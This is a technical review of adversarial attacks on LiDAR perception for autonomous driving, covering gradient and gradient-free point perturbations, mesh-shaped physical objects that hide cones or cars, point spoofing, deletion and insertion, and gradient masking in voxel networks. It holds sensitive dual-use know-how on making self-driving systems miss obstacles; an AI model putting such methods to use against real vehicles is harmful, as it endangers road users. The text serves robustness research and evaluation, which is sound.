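An attacker gains little from using soft occupancy against Cylinder3D, because a well-tuned naive attack with a 1 cm budget already cuts its mIoU by more than half. At larger budgets, some of the damage doesn't require a gradient. In the preprint, random shifts of up to 2 cm reduce the IoU for road from 94.6% to 51.6%, while cars stay at 95.3%. Cars are harder to hide with any of these methods. In the 2024 article, their IoU with the same budget is 59.25% under the naive attack and 55.84% under LGM.

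This does not hold for all LiDAR networks. SECOND also receives coordinates in its features, but the naive attack hardly affects it, even with a budget several times larger, so including coordinates is evidently not enough to make the naive gradient effective. The encoder may matter more. Cylinder3D and PointPillars process each point separately before merging the points in a cell, while SECOND averages the points first.

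SECOND would therefore be a better test of LGM on driving data than Cylinder3D. It has 5 cm voxels and a sparse 3D network, and its response to moved points seems to depend mainly on which voxels they occupy, so soft occupancy should help. However, Tao and colleagues' point cloud experiments cover only segmentation and single-object classification, not detection.

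## How are attacks carried over to physical objects and real sensors?

The attacks described so far edit a list of coordinates, so they can move each point in any direction. A real LiDAR sensor, however, measures distance along a fixed set of rays, and altering the scene can only make a ray end sooner or later. For a physical attack, researchers therefore optimise the shape of an object. They simulate the points the sensor would return from it, sort these points into the target network's voxel grid, and backpropagate the network's loss through these steps to the object's surface.

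### How a change of shape moves the points

The object is a mesh, a surface of flat triangles, and the attack moves their corners, or vertices. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced such an attack under the name LiDAR-Adv. They took the ray directions from a recorded road scan by dividing each point's coordinates by its distance from the sensor. On a ray with direction $r_i$, the simulated point is

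$$p_i = t_i \, r_i ,$$

where $t_i$ is the distance to the nearest surface on that ray. The simulation also deletes the background points that the object would hide.

If the ray hits a triangle with normal $n$ and corners $v_1, v_2, v_3$, elementary geometry gives the distance and its derivative with respect to corner $k$:

$$t = \frac{n \cdot v_1}{n \cdot r}, \qquad \frac{\partial t}{\partial v_k} = b_k \, \frac{n^{\top}}{n \cdot r} .$$

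The weight $b_k$ is 1 if the ray hits corner $k$ and falls to 0 at the opposite edge, and the three weights sum to 1. If $b_k = 0.5$ and the triangle faces the sensor squarely, moving the corner 2 cm towards the sensor brings the point 1 cm closer. If the triangle is instead tilted by 60°, moving the corner 2 cm along the normal shifts the point by 2 cm. Sliding the corner within the triangle's plane does not move the point.

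The chain rule then gives the gradient on a vertex as a sum over the rays that hit the triangles around it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = \sum_i b_{ik} \, \frac{r_i \cdot \partial L/\partial p_i}{n_i \cdot r_i} \, n_i .$$

The product $r_i \cdot \partial L/\partial p_i$ keeps only the part of each point's gradient along its ray. For a gradient in a random direction, that part averages half the gradient's length. Neighbouring points also share vertices, so the attack can't move them independently.

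These formulas hold as long as each ray keeps hitting the same triangle. At the object's outline, a tiny change in shape can make a ray miss the object and hit the road metres behind it. This jump is a discontinuity in the simulated sensor, before the points reach the grid, and the derivative does not account for it.

An object also receives few rays. The sensor that recorded KITTI spaces its rays about 0.4° apart vertically, according to *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). At 20 m, the rows of rays are 14 cm apart, about 1.4 times the height of a SECOND voxel. A traffic cone 1 m high catches about 20 rows at 7 m and only four at 35 m.

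### Which links need a stand-in?

The full chain has four links, and two of them lack a usable derivative.

| Link | Usable derivative? | What attackers do |
|---|---|---|
| Vertices to simulated points | Yes, while rays stay on the same triangles | Use the ray formula |
| Points to grid features | No, or only in part | Smooth the features, or search without gradients |
| Grid features to network output | Yes | Back-propagate as usual |
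| Network output to final list of objects | No | Attack the network's confidence values instead |

Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving platform, groups grid cells into objects by fixed rules after the network has run. LiDAR-Adv targets the network rather than these rules, lowering its confidence in the cells that the object covers. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to systems that merge camera and LiDAR detections. Its version, MSF-ADV, lowers the sum of the two networks' confidences. If neither network reports the object, there are no detections of it to merge.

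The grid features are the harder problem. Apollo 2.0, the system LiDAR-Adv attacks, groups points into pillars and describes each pillar by eight numbers: the maximum and mean height of its points, the intensity of the highest point, the mean intensity, the number of points, whether the pillar contains any points, and the pillar's distance and direction from the sensor. None of these includes a point's own horizontal position, so with the assignment to pillars fixed, only the two height features change when a simulated point moves. On a ray that slopes down by 10°, moving a point 2 cm along the ray changes its height by 3.5 mm and its horizontal position by almost 2 cm. The naive gradient does not account for the horizontal movement.

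### Smoothing Apollo's features

LiDAR-Adv replaces the hard assignment with the linear interpolation that Tao and colleagues later compared with their sigmoid. It shares each point among the eight nearest cells of a 3D grid. A cell's share is the product of $1-d_i$ over the three axes, where $d_i$ is again the distance to the cell's centre along axis $i$, in cell widths. Summing the shares in a cell gives a soft count, and weighting each cell's height by its soft count gives a soft mean height. For the maximum height and the feature that records whether there are any points, LiDAR-Adv uses the straight-through trick described earlier, with the hard 0-or-1 step on the forward pass and the identity on the backward pass.

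Cao and colleagues found linear interpolation too inaccurate. Its soft features changed the network's output enough to make it harder for an object optimised on them to fool the real system. They then tried a steeper curve based on the hyperbolic tangent, and finally a blend of the two, with a parameter that trades accuracy against usable gradients.

A worked example in the 2021 paper shows the gain in accuracy. A point lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 cell widths from the centre of its cell along the three axes. Linear interpolation gives the cell a share of $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$, although the point is well inside. The steep curve gives 1.0. For cells of width 1, each factor of the steep version is

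$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 \tanh\!\big(\mu(d_i - \tfrac12)\big) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(2\mu(d_i-\tfrac12)\big)},$$

which is the sigmoid of Tao and colleagues' soft occupancy with $\lambda = 2\mu$. Both teams therefore arrived at the same function for deciding whether a point is in a cell, and both found that linear interpolation was a poor substitute.

As in soft occupancy, a steep curve is accurate but gives almost no gradient to points well inside a cell. Cao and colleagues report that MSF-ADV's success depended more on $\mu$ than on any other setting they varied.

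Soft occupancy gives a point almost no gradient when several others already fill its voxel. The Apollo attacks instead use the derivative of the point count as the derivative of occupancy, so every point gets the same gradient as if it were alone. This overstates how much one point can change occupancy, but it helps when the attack has to move a group of points out of a voxel together, as happens when a surface moves.

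### Results in simulation and on the road

LiDAR-Adv started from a cube and tried to hide it at 45 combinations of position and orientation. It succeeded in 32 cases (71%) with a 50 cm cube and in 23 (51%) with a 75 cm cube. Larger objects return more points, so they should be harder to hide. LiDAR-Adv also optimised single objects for many positions at once, and these evaded detection in more than 90 of 100 trials at positions that the optimisation had not used.

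MSF-ADV was stronger, although it also had to fool a camera network. Cao and colleagues tested a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, each in 100 KITTI scenes where the system detected the unmodified object. Each vertex could move up to 2 cm along each axis (an $\ell_\infty$ budget). The cone and the bench evaded both networks in every scene, and the toy car evaded them in 91 to 97 scenes, depending on the pair of networks. The cone's success rate fell to 93% with a 1 cm budget and 76% with a 0.5 cm budget.

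The attack averaged its loss over random positions and rotations so that the cone would work from different distances. This raised the success rate at distances of 5 to 35 m from about 80% to 96%. The random positions and rotations also change where the cell boundaries fall on the object. Averaging can't replace the smoothing, however, because the average of many zero derivatives is still zero.

The smoothed gradient contributes more in some studies than in others. All three teams compared it with an evolutionary search, which tries random shape changes and keeps the best. The search needs no gradient and can use the real grid features.

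| Attack | Object | Gradient | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv | 50 cm cube | 71% | 62% |
| LiDAR-Adv | 75 cm cube | 51% | 36% |
| MSF-ADV | Traffic cone | 100% | 9% |

The third study, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020), found that the two methods did about equally well. The perturbation budget may explain the difference. Tu and colleagues let a sphere more than a metre wide deform into almost any shape within a box, so many different shapes may have worked. MSF-ADV allowed changes of only 2 cm per axis and had to fool two sensors at once, leaving far fewer solutions for a random search to find. Random noise of similar size made the cone disappear in only 8% of scenes.

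Two experiments tested printed objects on a road. In 2019, a car with a LiDAR sensor drove past an object made with LiDAR-Adv, and Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames but detected an ordinary box in 12 of 18. The later paper describes a similar test with a 75 cm cube and a newer version of Apollo's LiDAR network, which detected the optimised cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain one in 84 of 99. The difference is large in both tests, but successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so there were far fewer independent trials than frames.

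Cao and colleagues tested hiding an object from both camera and LiDAR in a model at about one-seventh scale. The optimised cone evaded both sensors at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of them. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the optimised cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100. They did not run the complete attack against a self-driving car on a real road because of cost and safety.

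### Objects on car roofs

Tu and colleagues placed a simulated object on the roof of a car to hide the car itself, and optimised one shape for all cars in KITTI instead of one for each scene. They report results on recorded scans, but no physical test.

Their main victim was PIXOR, a bird's-eye-view detector that takes a grid of occupancy voxels as input. Since each voxel is 0 or 1, no gradient reaches the points, so the team used an evolutionary search. They also trained a second version of PIXOR on density voxels, in which each point contributes to nearby voxels by linear interpolation. This version's gradient is exact because the victim itself receives smooth features, whereas in the Apollo attacks the attacker differentiates a smooth approximation of the victim's hard features.

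All attacks used the evolutionary search so that the detectors could be compared. An attack succeeded if the detector found a car, at an overlap of 0.7, before the object was placed on its roof but not after. The success rate was 80.9% on PIXOR with density voxels, 77.3% on PIXOR with occupancy voxels, 57.5% on PointPillars and 32.3% on PointRCNN. The smooth features of density voxels therefore made PIXOR only slightly easier to attack than occupancy voxels did.

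However, cars close to the sensor were the easiest to hide from the density version and the hardest to hide from the occupancy version. Tu and colleagues suspect that the precision of the input is responsible. Nearby objects return many points, and a density value registers each of them, whereas an occupancy value stays at 1 whether the voxel holds one point or fifty.

They also replaced PIXOR's occupancy grid with the learned pillar features of PointPillars, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and this made it considerably more robust. The result is surprising because PointPillars was the weakest detector in the experiments with freely moved points. A likely explanation is that centimetre shifts exploit the pillar network's sensitivity to local offsets, while a large object adds new points above the roof, which a learned encoder may be better at telling apart from the car.

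### Do these objects work only because they are unfamiliar?

Zhang and colleagues argue that rooftop attacks succeed because the training data contain no comparable objects, and that adding some would mitigate the problem. Tu and colleagues' defence results support this. When they retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs and then optimised a new object against the retrained network, the attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%. Average precision on ordinary scans did not fall (74.4% before, 74.9% after). Unmodified objects also worked against the original network to some extent, with a couch on the roof hiding the car in 23.3% of cases and a canoe in 26.9%.

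Optimising an object's shape adds to the effect of its unfamiliarity. When Tu and colleagues deformed the couch by at most 3 cm, the success rate rose to 68.6%, and a separate shape classifier still recognised it as a couch about as often as before. A couch on a roof is equally rare with or without the deformation, so the increase must come from the optimisation. The rate rose to 59.5% for the canoe, but only from 14.1% to 23.3% for a chair. Even after retraining, optimised versions of the household objects succeeded in 7 to 20% of cases.

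Cao and colleagues give a similar reply, noting that their attack hid the toy car in at least 91% of scenes although cars are common in training data. The argument is weaker than it looks, since a toy car 1.6 m long is not a typical car. After they retrained on attacked inputs, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time with the bench. But they could retrain only the camera network, because Baidu has not released Apollo's training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would make a LiDAR network more resistant.

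The 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues strengthens the objection for sparse voxel networks. They put either a plain sphere or an optimised object on car roofs and measured the share of its clean mAP that each detector lost (100% minus the mAP ratio). They optimised the objects on KITTI and tested them on KITTI and in the CARLA simulator.

| Detector | KITTI, sphere | KITTI, optimised | CARLA, sphere | CARLA, optimised |
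|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

Optimising the object helped against all four detectors on KITTI, but in CARLA it helped only against PointRCNN, the one detector without a voxel grid. Against the three sparse voxel networks, a plain sphere was as effective as the optimised object or slightly more so. Most of the effect in CARLA thus seems to come from having any large object on the roof. One weakness of the comparison is that Cheng and colleagues took each detector's own output on clean scans as the correct answer, because CARLA lacks suitable bounding boxes.

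The gradient may be part of the reason. Cheng and colleagues compute it through the detector and describe no smooth replacement for voxelisation. For a network such as SECOND, the gradient would then reach the object only through the mean features, which have little influence on the output. Optimisation also made the least difference for SECOND on KITTI. A test with soft occupancy in the gradient computation would show whether voxel networks resist shaped objects or the attack had a poor gradient.

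By contrast, in a simulated scene where another car cuts in, PointPillars had an mAP of 0.61 with nothing on the roof, 0.58 with a sphere and 0.33 with an optimised object. Cheng and colleagues also printed one of their objects and showed that it affected detection with a real sensor and a small car. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

### Injecting false points

Signal spoofing attacks the sensor instead of the scene, making it register laser returns from objects that don't exist. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues report two scenarios run in Apollo's simulator with data recorded on a real drive. False points made a moving car brake hard in one and kept a stationary car from setting off in the other. Tu and colleagues doubt that an attacker could keep the false points consistent while the sensor moves, and Cheng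 and colleagues add that weather and sensor noise often limit such attacks outside the laboratory.

### Are small free movements realistic?

Zhang and colleagues also defend attacks on free coordinates by arguing that such perturbations are plausible even without an attacker, since LiDAR range measurements always contain some error. Rotating sensors like the one used for KITTI are usually specified as accurate to about 2 cm. By that standard, $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.5 and 1 cm are within the normal error, and 3 cm is slightly above it. Budgets of 5 to 10 cm, at which PointPillars collapsed and SECOND lost the most accuracy, are several times too large. The 1 cm $\ell_\infty$ budget in the segmentation experiments lets a point move up to 1.7 cm in a straight line, which is also within the normal error.

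A perturbation can match the size of a sensor's range error without resembling it, because range error acts only along the ray. Moving a point 5 cm sideways at a distance of 20 m would require a 0.14° error in the ray's direction. Measurement errors also vary more or less randomly from point to point, whereas an attack coordinates the shifts of thousands of points. For example, random 1 cm shifts hardly affected Cylinder3D, while gradient attacks with the same limit reduced its mIoU by more than half.

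## Can an attacker do without the coordinate gradient?

On a voxel grid, the direction of the coordinate gradient is its least reliable part. Following SECOND's gradient could even improve its detections, while reversing the gradient made them worse. Some attacks avoid this problem by deleting or adding points, by measuring how the output responds to trial changes, or by training another network to change the voxels directly.

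### Deleting points

The deletion attack of Zhang and colleagues scores each point by the length of its gradient. The gradient's direction doesn't affect the score, so the attack needs the gradient only to rank points. In a scan of 100,000 points, deleting 2% over ten rounds means removing about 200 points per round. Gkillas and colleagues use the same score in their testing tool.

With mean voxel features, the shared gradient gives all points in a voxel the same score. The attack therefore ranks voxels in effect, and tends to rank those with few points higher because each point's gradient is larger. It usually deletes all the points in a voxel together, which empties the voxel and removes it from the sparse convolution. Moving points along the gradient empties a voxel only by chance. The score is only a rough guide, because it measures the effect of a small shift in the mean, not of losing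 the voxel.

The size of the change to the scan suggests that the attack clears space. For SECOND, the Chamfer distance is 0.0260 after deleting points and 0.0125 after moving them within a 10 cm budget, even though deletion leaves 98% of the points untouched. The deleted points must therefore lie roughly a metre from the nearest surviving point on average, so the attack removes isolated points or whole patches rather than just thinning dense surfaces.

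Zhang and colleagues report these mAP ratios on KITTI, in percent, for attacks that delete 2% of the points, insert 164 points with shifts of up to 30 cm, or move points by up to 10 cm.

| Detector | Movement | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.80 | 67.92 | 85.50 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 80.24 | 64.84 | 91.45 |
| Part-A² | 75.11 | 64.54 | 92.58 |
| PDV | 61.61 | 48.13 | 64.14 |
| PointPillars | 7.28 | 65.14 | 89.80 |
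| PV-RCNN | 49.80 | 63.21 | 90.56 |
| 3DSSD | 19.07 | 57.75 | 68.27 |
| PointRCNN | 14.44 | 68.49 | 72.86 |
| Average | 47.29 | 62.50 | 81.89 |

Voxel-based detectors lose their large advantage over point-based ones when the attacker deletes points instead of moving them. When points are moved, the four sparse voxel detectors at the top of the table average 71.9%, compared with 16.8% for the point-based 3DSSD and PointRCNN. When points are deleted, the averages are 61.4% and 63.1%. PointRCNN, one of the weakest detectors against moved points, is the strongest against deleted ones. The advantage of voxel networks therefore seems specific to attacks that move points.

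Which points are removed matters more than how many. As a possible defence, Zhang and colleagues randomly removed another 5% of the points from the attacked scans. SECOND's ratio barely changed, at 68.16%, although the scans had now lost more than three times as many points as the attack alone removed.

Sparse scans are more vulnerable to point deletion. Zhang and colleagues found the detectors more robust on Waymo than on KITTI, and attribute this to Waymo's higher resolution. Chandorkar and colleagues likewise attribute the damage from deletion on nuScenes to its sparse 32-beam scans. This fits how sparse convolution works, since it skips empty voxels, and a voxel with one or two points is easy to empty.

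### Adding points

Insertion still needs a direction in which to move the copied points. Each copy starts in the same voxel as the original point, where it only gives that point more weight in the voxel's mean. To change occupancy, it has to reach an empty voxel, which a 30 cm budget allows in a grid with 5 cm voxels. But 164 inserted points can occupy at most 164 new voxels, and the scan already occupies thousands.

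Insertion is the weakest of the three attacks, with an average ratio of 81.89%, but the comparison is uneven because deletion affects about twelve times as many points in a scan of 100,000. Larger shifts do not reliably make insertion stronger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger shifts move the new points away from the places where those points would interfere most.

PDV, a two-stage voxel detector, has the highest mAP on clean scans (75.91%) but is the most vulnerable of the eight to both deletion and insertion. It uses point density as a feature and adjusts its confidence in each proposed box according to the number of points inside. Adding or deleting points changes that number even if the object's shape stays much the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain PDV's vulnerability, but they did not test a version of PDV without the point count.

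The size of PDV's disadvantage under insertion is uncertain. In a separate comparison of training methods, Zhang and colleagues' mAP values give ratios of 77% for the normally trained PDV and 78% for PointRCNN. The training in that comparison used added points with a 5 cm budget, so PDV may have done better because the test used a smaller budget.

Chandorkar and colleagues found much larger effects with another white-box attack, which lowers both the class probability and the estimated overlap of each box. The table gives the drop in average precision on nuScenes, as a percentage of the clean value. The last two columns cover cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists.

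| Detector | Grid | Cars, insertion | Cars, deletion | Vulnerable road users, insertion | Vulnerable road users, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | voxels | 3.9 | 15.1 | 21.9 | 31.7 |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | 7.8 | 20.6 | 31.8 | 34.8 |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | 32.2 | 24.6 | 54.8 | 41.1 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 85.4 | 25.9 | 36.5 | 17.7 |

PointPillars loses 85.4% of its average precision for cars when this attack adds points, but only about 10% of its mAP in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The two studies differ in dataset, budget and loss function, so the small average drop in Zhang and colleagues' study is weak evidence of how much harm added points can do.

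Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the weakness of the pillar networks to their coarse grid, which merges all heights into one cell. The encoder may also contribute, because in PointPillars one added point can set an entry of the pillar's feature if it produces the largest value, however many points the pillar already holds. In a mean feature, the same point has a weight of only $1/(N_V+1)$. PillarNeSt combines the maximum with an average, and insertion harms its detection of cars less but its detection of vulnerable road users more.

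### Measuring a direction from the outputs

An attacker who can run the network but not back-propagate through it can move a coordinate by a small amount $h$ and record how the loss changes. The finite difference

$$\frac{L(P + h\,e_k) - L(P)}{h} ,$$

where $e_k$ selects coordinate $k$, estimates the slope. Both losses come from complete runs of the network, including voxelisation. If the point crosses a boundary, the estimate therefore includes the jump that back-propagation misses.

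In the earlier example with points at 0.020 and 0.048 m, back-propagation gives the second point a gradient of 0.5. Moving that point forward by 5 mm takes it out of the voxel, so the mean falls from 0.034 to 0.020 m and the finite difference is −2.8. From this, the attacker learns not to push the point forward. A trial step of 1 mm would have left the point inside the voxel and given 0.5 again, so trial steps need to be about as long as the moves the attacker plans to make.

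Moving one point at a time has the same blind spot as soft occupancy. If a voxel holds five points, no single trial shows what would happen if all five left. Random trials that move every point at once can register such joint changes. A common estimate averages over $m$ random displacements $U_j$, whose entries are independent and normally distributed:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(P+\sigma U_j) - L(P - \sigma U_j)}{2\sigma}\, U_j .$$

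On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean loss over random jitter of the points with standard deviation $\sigma$. Soft occupancy approximates similar smoothing, but here the attacker doesn't need to know the network's structure or choose a substitute function.

Testing each coordinate separately is slow. A scan of 100,000 points has 300,000 coordinates, so estimating one gradient takes 300,000 forward passes. At SECOND's speed of about 30 scans per second, that is 2.8 hours for one gradient and more than four days for a 40-step attack. Random displacements need fewer forward passes but give a noisy direction. For a nearly linear loss with $d$ coordinates, the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and an estimate from $m$ random displacements is about $\sqrt{m/(m+d)}$. With 2,000 displacements of the whole scan, it is only 0.08.

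Restricting the attack to one object makes it much faster. A nearby car with 500 points has 1,500 coordinates. Testing all of them takes about 50 seconds per step, so a 40-step attack takes about half an hour. With 500 random displacements instead, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.5. Distant cars have fewer points and take even less time to attack.

### When the attacker sees only labels

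If the network returns only a class label, a small change to the input usually leaves the label the same, so finite differences measure a slope of zero, just as they do for rounding. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, avoid this by working at the decision boundary, where small changes do switch the label.

Their attack starts with an object and an example of the class that the object should imitate. It links each point to its ten nearest neighbours, describes both shapes by their smooth and detailed components on these graphs, and blends the components. This distorts the shape less than averaging the coordinates would. The attack then finds a blend on the boundary between the two classes and moves along the boundary to bring the shape closer to the original object. In each round, it uses extra queries to estimate which direction is perpendicular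 to the boundary.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six networks, none of them voxel-based: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PAConv, SimpleView and CurveNet. All six classified single ModelNet40 objects with 1,024 points. SimpleView is the closest to a voxel-based network because it turns the points into depth images, but it has no 3D voxel grid. The results therefore do not show whether the search works when points move from one voxel to another.

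The attack succeeded on every tested object, with an average of 2,405 queries for PointNet, 2,800 for PointNet++ and 2,660 for DGCNN. With a limit of 500 queries, it still succeeded on 82.4% of objects for PointNet. These counts are hard to reconcile with the stated settings, under which estimating the direction takes $30\sqrt{t}$ queries in round $t$, or about 20,000 over the planned 100 rounds. The PointNet average would fit if most runs stopped after about 23 rounds.

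Applying the method to a driving scan would take a larger query budget, because a scan has about a hundred times as many points. A detector also returns a list of boxes instead of one label, so the attacker would have to define success for a particular object, for example as the detector no longer returning a box for it.

### Searching with a few added points

An attacker can also shorten the search by optimising fewer points. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) places a small group of new points within 20 cm of the target and simulates how a LiDAR would scan them. A genetic algorithm treats the points' coordinates as chromosomes. It uses the detector's prediction score to select the most effective groups, then recombines them and introduces random changes. It also favours points that stay close to the target and to one another. Simulated annealing then refines the result, sometimes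 accepting a worse solution so that the search does not get stuck.

The search doesn't need a gradient, so it works the same way whether or not a point crosses a voxel boundary. Chen and colleagues tested it on PointRCNN, PointPillars and PV-RCNN++ (a later version of PV-RCNN), which include both a pillar network and a sparse voxel network. They report success rates of up to 90% with an added object smaller than 0.1% of the target's volume.

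Chandorkar and colleagues could not reproduce an effect of that size. On nuScenes, LiDAttack lowered average precision by at most 0.3% for cars and 2.6% for vulnerable road users on any of their four detectors. On PointPillars, which both teams attacked, the drop for cars was 0.0%. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but results from a single search method are weak evidence for this. Success on chosen targets is also a different measure from average precision over a dataset, and the result of any search depends on how many queries it may use.

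### A network that produces the changes

*ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness* (Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues, 2025) trains a small convolutional network to attack a detector. The network comes just after the mean voxel features are computed, because voxelisation blocks the gradient. On KITTI, each voxel has four features, the means of its points' x, y, z and intensity, and the attacking network outputs a change to each.

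The network's eight layers process each voxel separately. Apart from a normalisation over the whole scan, the network uses only the voxel's own position and intensity, with no direct information about which neighbouring voxels are occupied or what object the voxel belongs to. The attack is therefore a learned distortion that varies with position and intensity, which is much more restricted than a change optimised for each scan.

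During training, the detector's weights stay fixed and the attacking network minimises

$$-L_{\text{det}} + 3L_{\text{intensity}} + 10L_{\text{bias}} + 10L_{\text{imbalance}} .$$

The first term rewards detection errors. The intensity term is the average length of the changes and does not refer to reflected light. The bias term is the length of the average change, and prevents the network from shifting the whole scene. The imbalance term is meant to stop the network from concentrating on one feature, but it depends only on the average change. If half the voxels move 10 cm forward and the other half 10 cm back, the bias and imbalance terms are both zero.

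Training takes 20 passes over 3,712 KITTI scans and uses gradients with respect to the voxel features. Once trained, the network needs only a forward pass, which adds 1.2 to 2.0 ms to the detector's 40 ms. Abraha and colleagues therefore call the method gradient-free, but that is true only after training.

On KITTI, the attack lowered SECOND's overall average precision by 8.3%. The drop was about 13% for pedestrians, 14% for cyclists and only 0.2% for cars. Detection of the hardest cars improved by 1.1%, which Abraha and colleagues attribute to noise. The attack changed the input by an average of 0.088% of its size, or 0.9 to 2.6 cm at distances of 10 to 30 m, and was allowed a maximum of 20 cm. On nuScenes, CenterPoint's weighted mAP fell by 24% overall, with drops of 68% for barriers and 9% for cars.

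An overall loss of 8.3% on SECOND is surprisingly large, since moving points by up to 10 cm without re-voxelisation reduced its mAP by only about 1%, and both attacks change the contents of voxels without moving them. The learned attack may do more damage because it also changes the mean intensity. A change of 0.05 in intensity and a shift of 5 cm add equally to the length of the perturbation, but 0.05 is substantial on KITTI's intensity scale of 0 to 1, while 5 cm is tiny next to coordinates of tens of metres. The studies also use different trained versions of SECOND, which could contribute to the difference. Repeating the learned attack with intensity held fixed would test the intensity explanation.

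### Can the changed features become points again?

Abraha and colleagues add the changes inside the detector and describe no step that converts them back into a scan. They say that turning such attacks into physical ones remains an open problem. Conversion is sometimes possible because the features are averages of points. If the attack changes the mean position of the points in voxel $V$ by $\delta_V$, moving each of those points by $\delta_V$ produces exactly that mean, provided no point enters or leaves the voxel.

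When some points in a voxel lack room to move, others can move further to compensate if the budget allows it. But the mean of points inside a voxel always lies inside it, so no arrangement of points within the voxel can produce a changed mean $f_V + \delta_V$ that falls outside it.

With 5 cm voxels, many of the changes would fail this test. If a voxel contains one point at a random position, a 2 cm shift along a horizontal axis moves the mean out of the voxel 40% of the time, and a shift of more than 5 cm always does. Voxels with several points have means closer to the centre, so they fail less often. Moving points also cannot reproduce the change in intensity, which the attacker would have to edit separately.

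Limiting each change so that the mean stays inside its voxel would allow the position changes to be converted into scans, and running SECOND on those scans would show how much of the 8.3% loss remains. The attack would still not change which voxels are occupied, so it could not exploit SECOND's apparent sensitivity to occupancy.

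## Are voxel-based networks robust, or only hard to attack?

When each detector is attacked using its own gradient with a 10 cm budget, SECOND keeps 70.80% of its mAP and PointRCNN keeps 14.44%. This shows that SECOND is more robust only if both attacks come about equally close to the most damaging displacement the budget allows. If SECOND's gradient is a poor guide to that displacement, its higher score may reflect a weaker attack.

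When a network masks its gradients, it appears robust because the gradients are useless to an attacker, not because its predictions are stable. Athalye and colleagues distinguish networks that learn misleading gradients during training from networks whose design makes gradients useless however they are trained, and they call the second case obfuscated gradients. One type, the shattered gradient, is missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation, and the rounding in voxelisation fits this description. Designers use voxels for speed and memory. Athalye and colleagues studied defences, but they note that a design can also break gradient descent unintentionally.

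### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking, and caution that the list may not catch every case. The table checks for these results in the four sparse voxel detectors that Zhang and colleagues attacked on KITTI: SECOND, Voxel R-CNN, Part-A² and PDV.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Evidence on the four detectors |
|---|---|---|
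| One step does more damage than many | Recomputing the gradient should help | Mixed: one step leaves PDV at 59.35% and PGD at 61.61%, but PGD is stronger on the other three |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The black-box attacker knows less | Present on all four, though barely on PDV |
| An unlimited budget does not bring full success | The attacker could replace the whole scan | No test above 10 cm |
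| Random sampling succeeds where the gradient fails | A gradient should beat guessing | No test |
| A larger budget does no more damage | It includes every smaller change | Present on SECOND, but only until the attack reverses its direction |

Zhang and colleagues stopped at 10 cm because larger shifts deform objects unrealistically. That limit is sensible for a realistic attacker, but larger shifts are still useful for testing the attack itself. An attacker who could move every point by several metres could scatter a car completely, so if the detector still seemed to find the car, the attack would be faulty.

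Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random samples within the perturbation budget. At SECOND's 30 scans per second, 100,000 tries take about 56 minutes per scan, which is practical for a few hundred scans on several processors. The closest existing evidence comes from segmentation on S3DIS, where the naive gradient attack on MinkowskiNet was barely better than random shifts.

Simple rule-based perturbations can also degrade detection without using a gradient. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) arranged perturbations in levels of increasing severity. Level 1 shifts random points in random directions, level 2 shifts random points towards the object's centre, and level 3 shifts the outer points, which define the contour, towards the centre. Level 4 adds or deletes points at random, and level 5 adds or deletes them on the contour. They tested SECOND, Part-A²,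 PointPillars, PV-RCNN, PointRCNN and VoxSeT, another grid-based detector, and none of the six was robust beyond level 1.

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari argue that failure against a fixed rule is more telling than failure against an optimised attack, because the rule was not fitted to the detector's weaknesses. Their result means that SECOND and Part-A² have weaknesses an attacker can exploit without using the networks' gradients, though it doesn't rank voxel networks against the others.

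### Attacks borrowed from other networks

Zhang and colleagues tried transfer attacks between detectors and from PointNet++, a segmentation network that processes points without voxelising them. The table gives mAP ratios on KITTI, in percent, for a 10 cm budget. The first three columns use PGD, and the last gives the lowest ratio from any of their point-moving attacks with this budget, including single-step and momentum versions.

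| Detector | Own gradient | Best transfer from another detector | Transfer from segmentation | Lowest of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.80 | 49.77 | 48.09 | 41.92 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 80.24 | 58.47 | 59.95 | 47.80 |
| Part-A² | 75.11 | 52.59 | 47.43 | 44.06 |
| PDV | 61.61 | 59.69 | 61.72 | 48.93 |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80 | 50.65 | 43.20 | 37.68 |
| PointPillars | 7.28 | 80.48 | 80.23 | 7.28 |
| 3DSSD | 19.07 | 55.52 | 62.15 | 19.07 |
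| PointRCNN | 14.44 | 56.67 | 56.88 | 14.44 |

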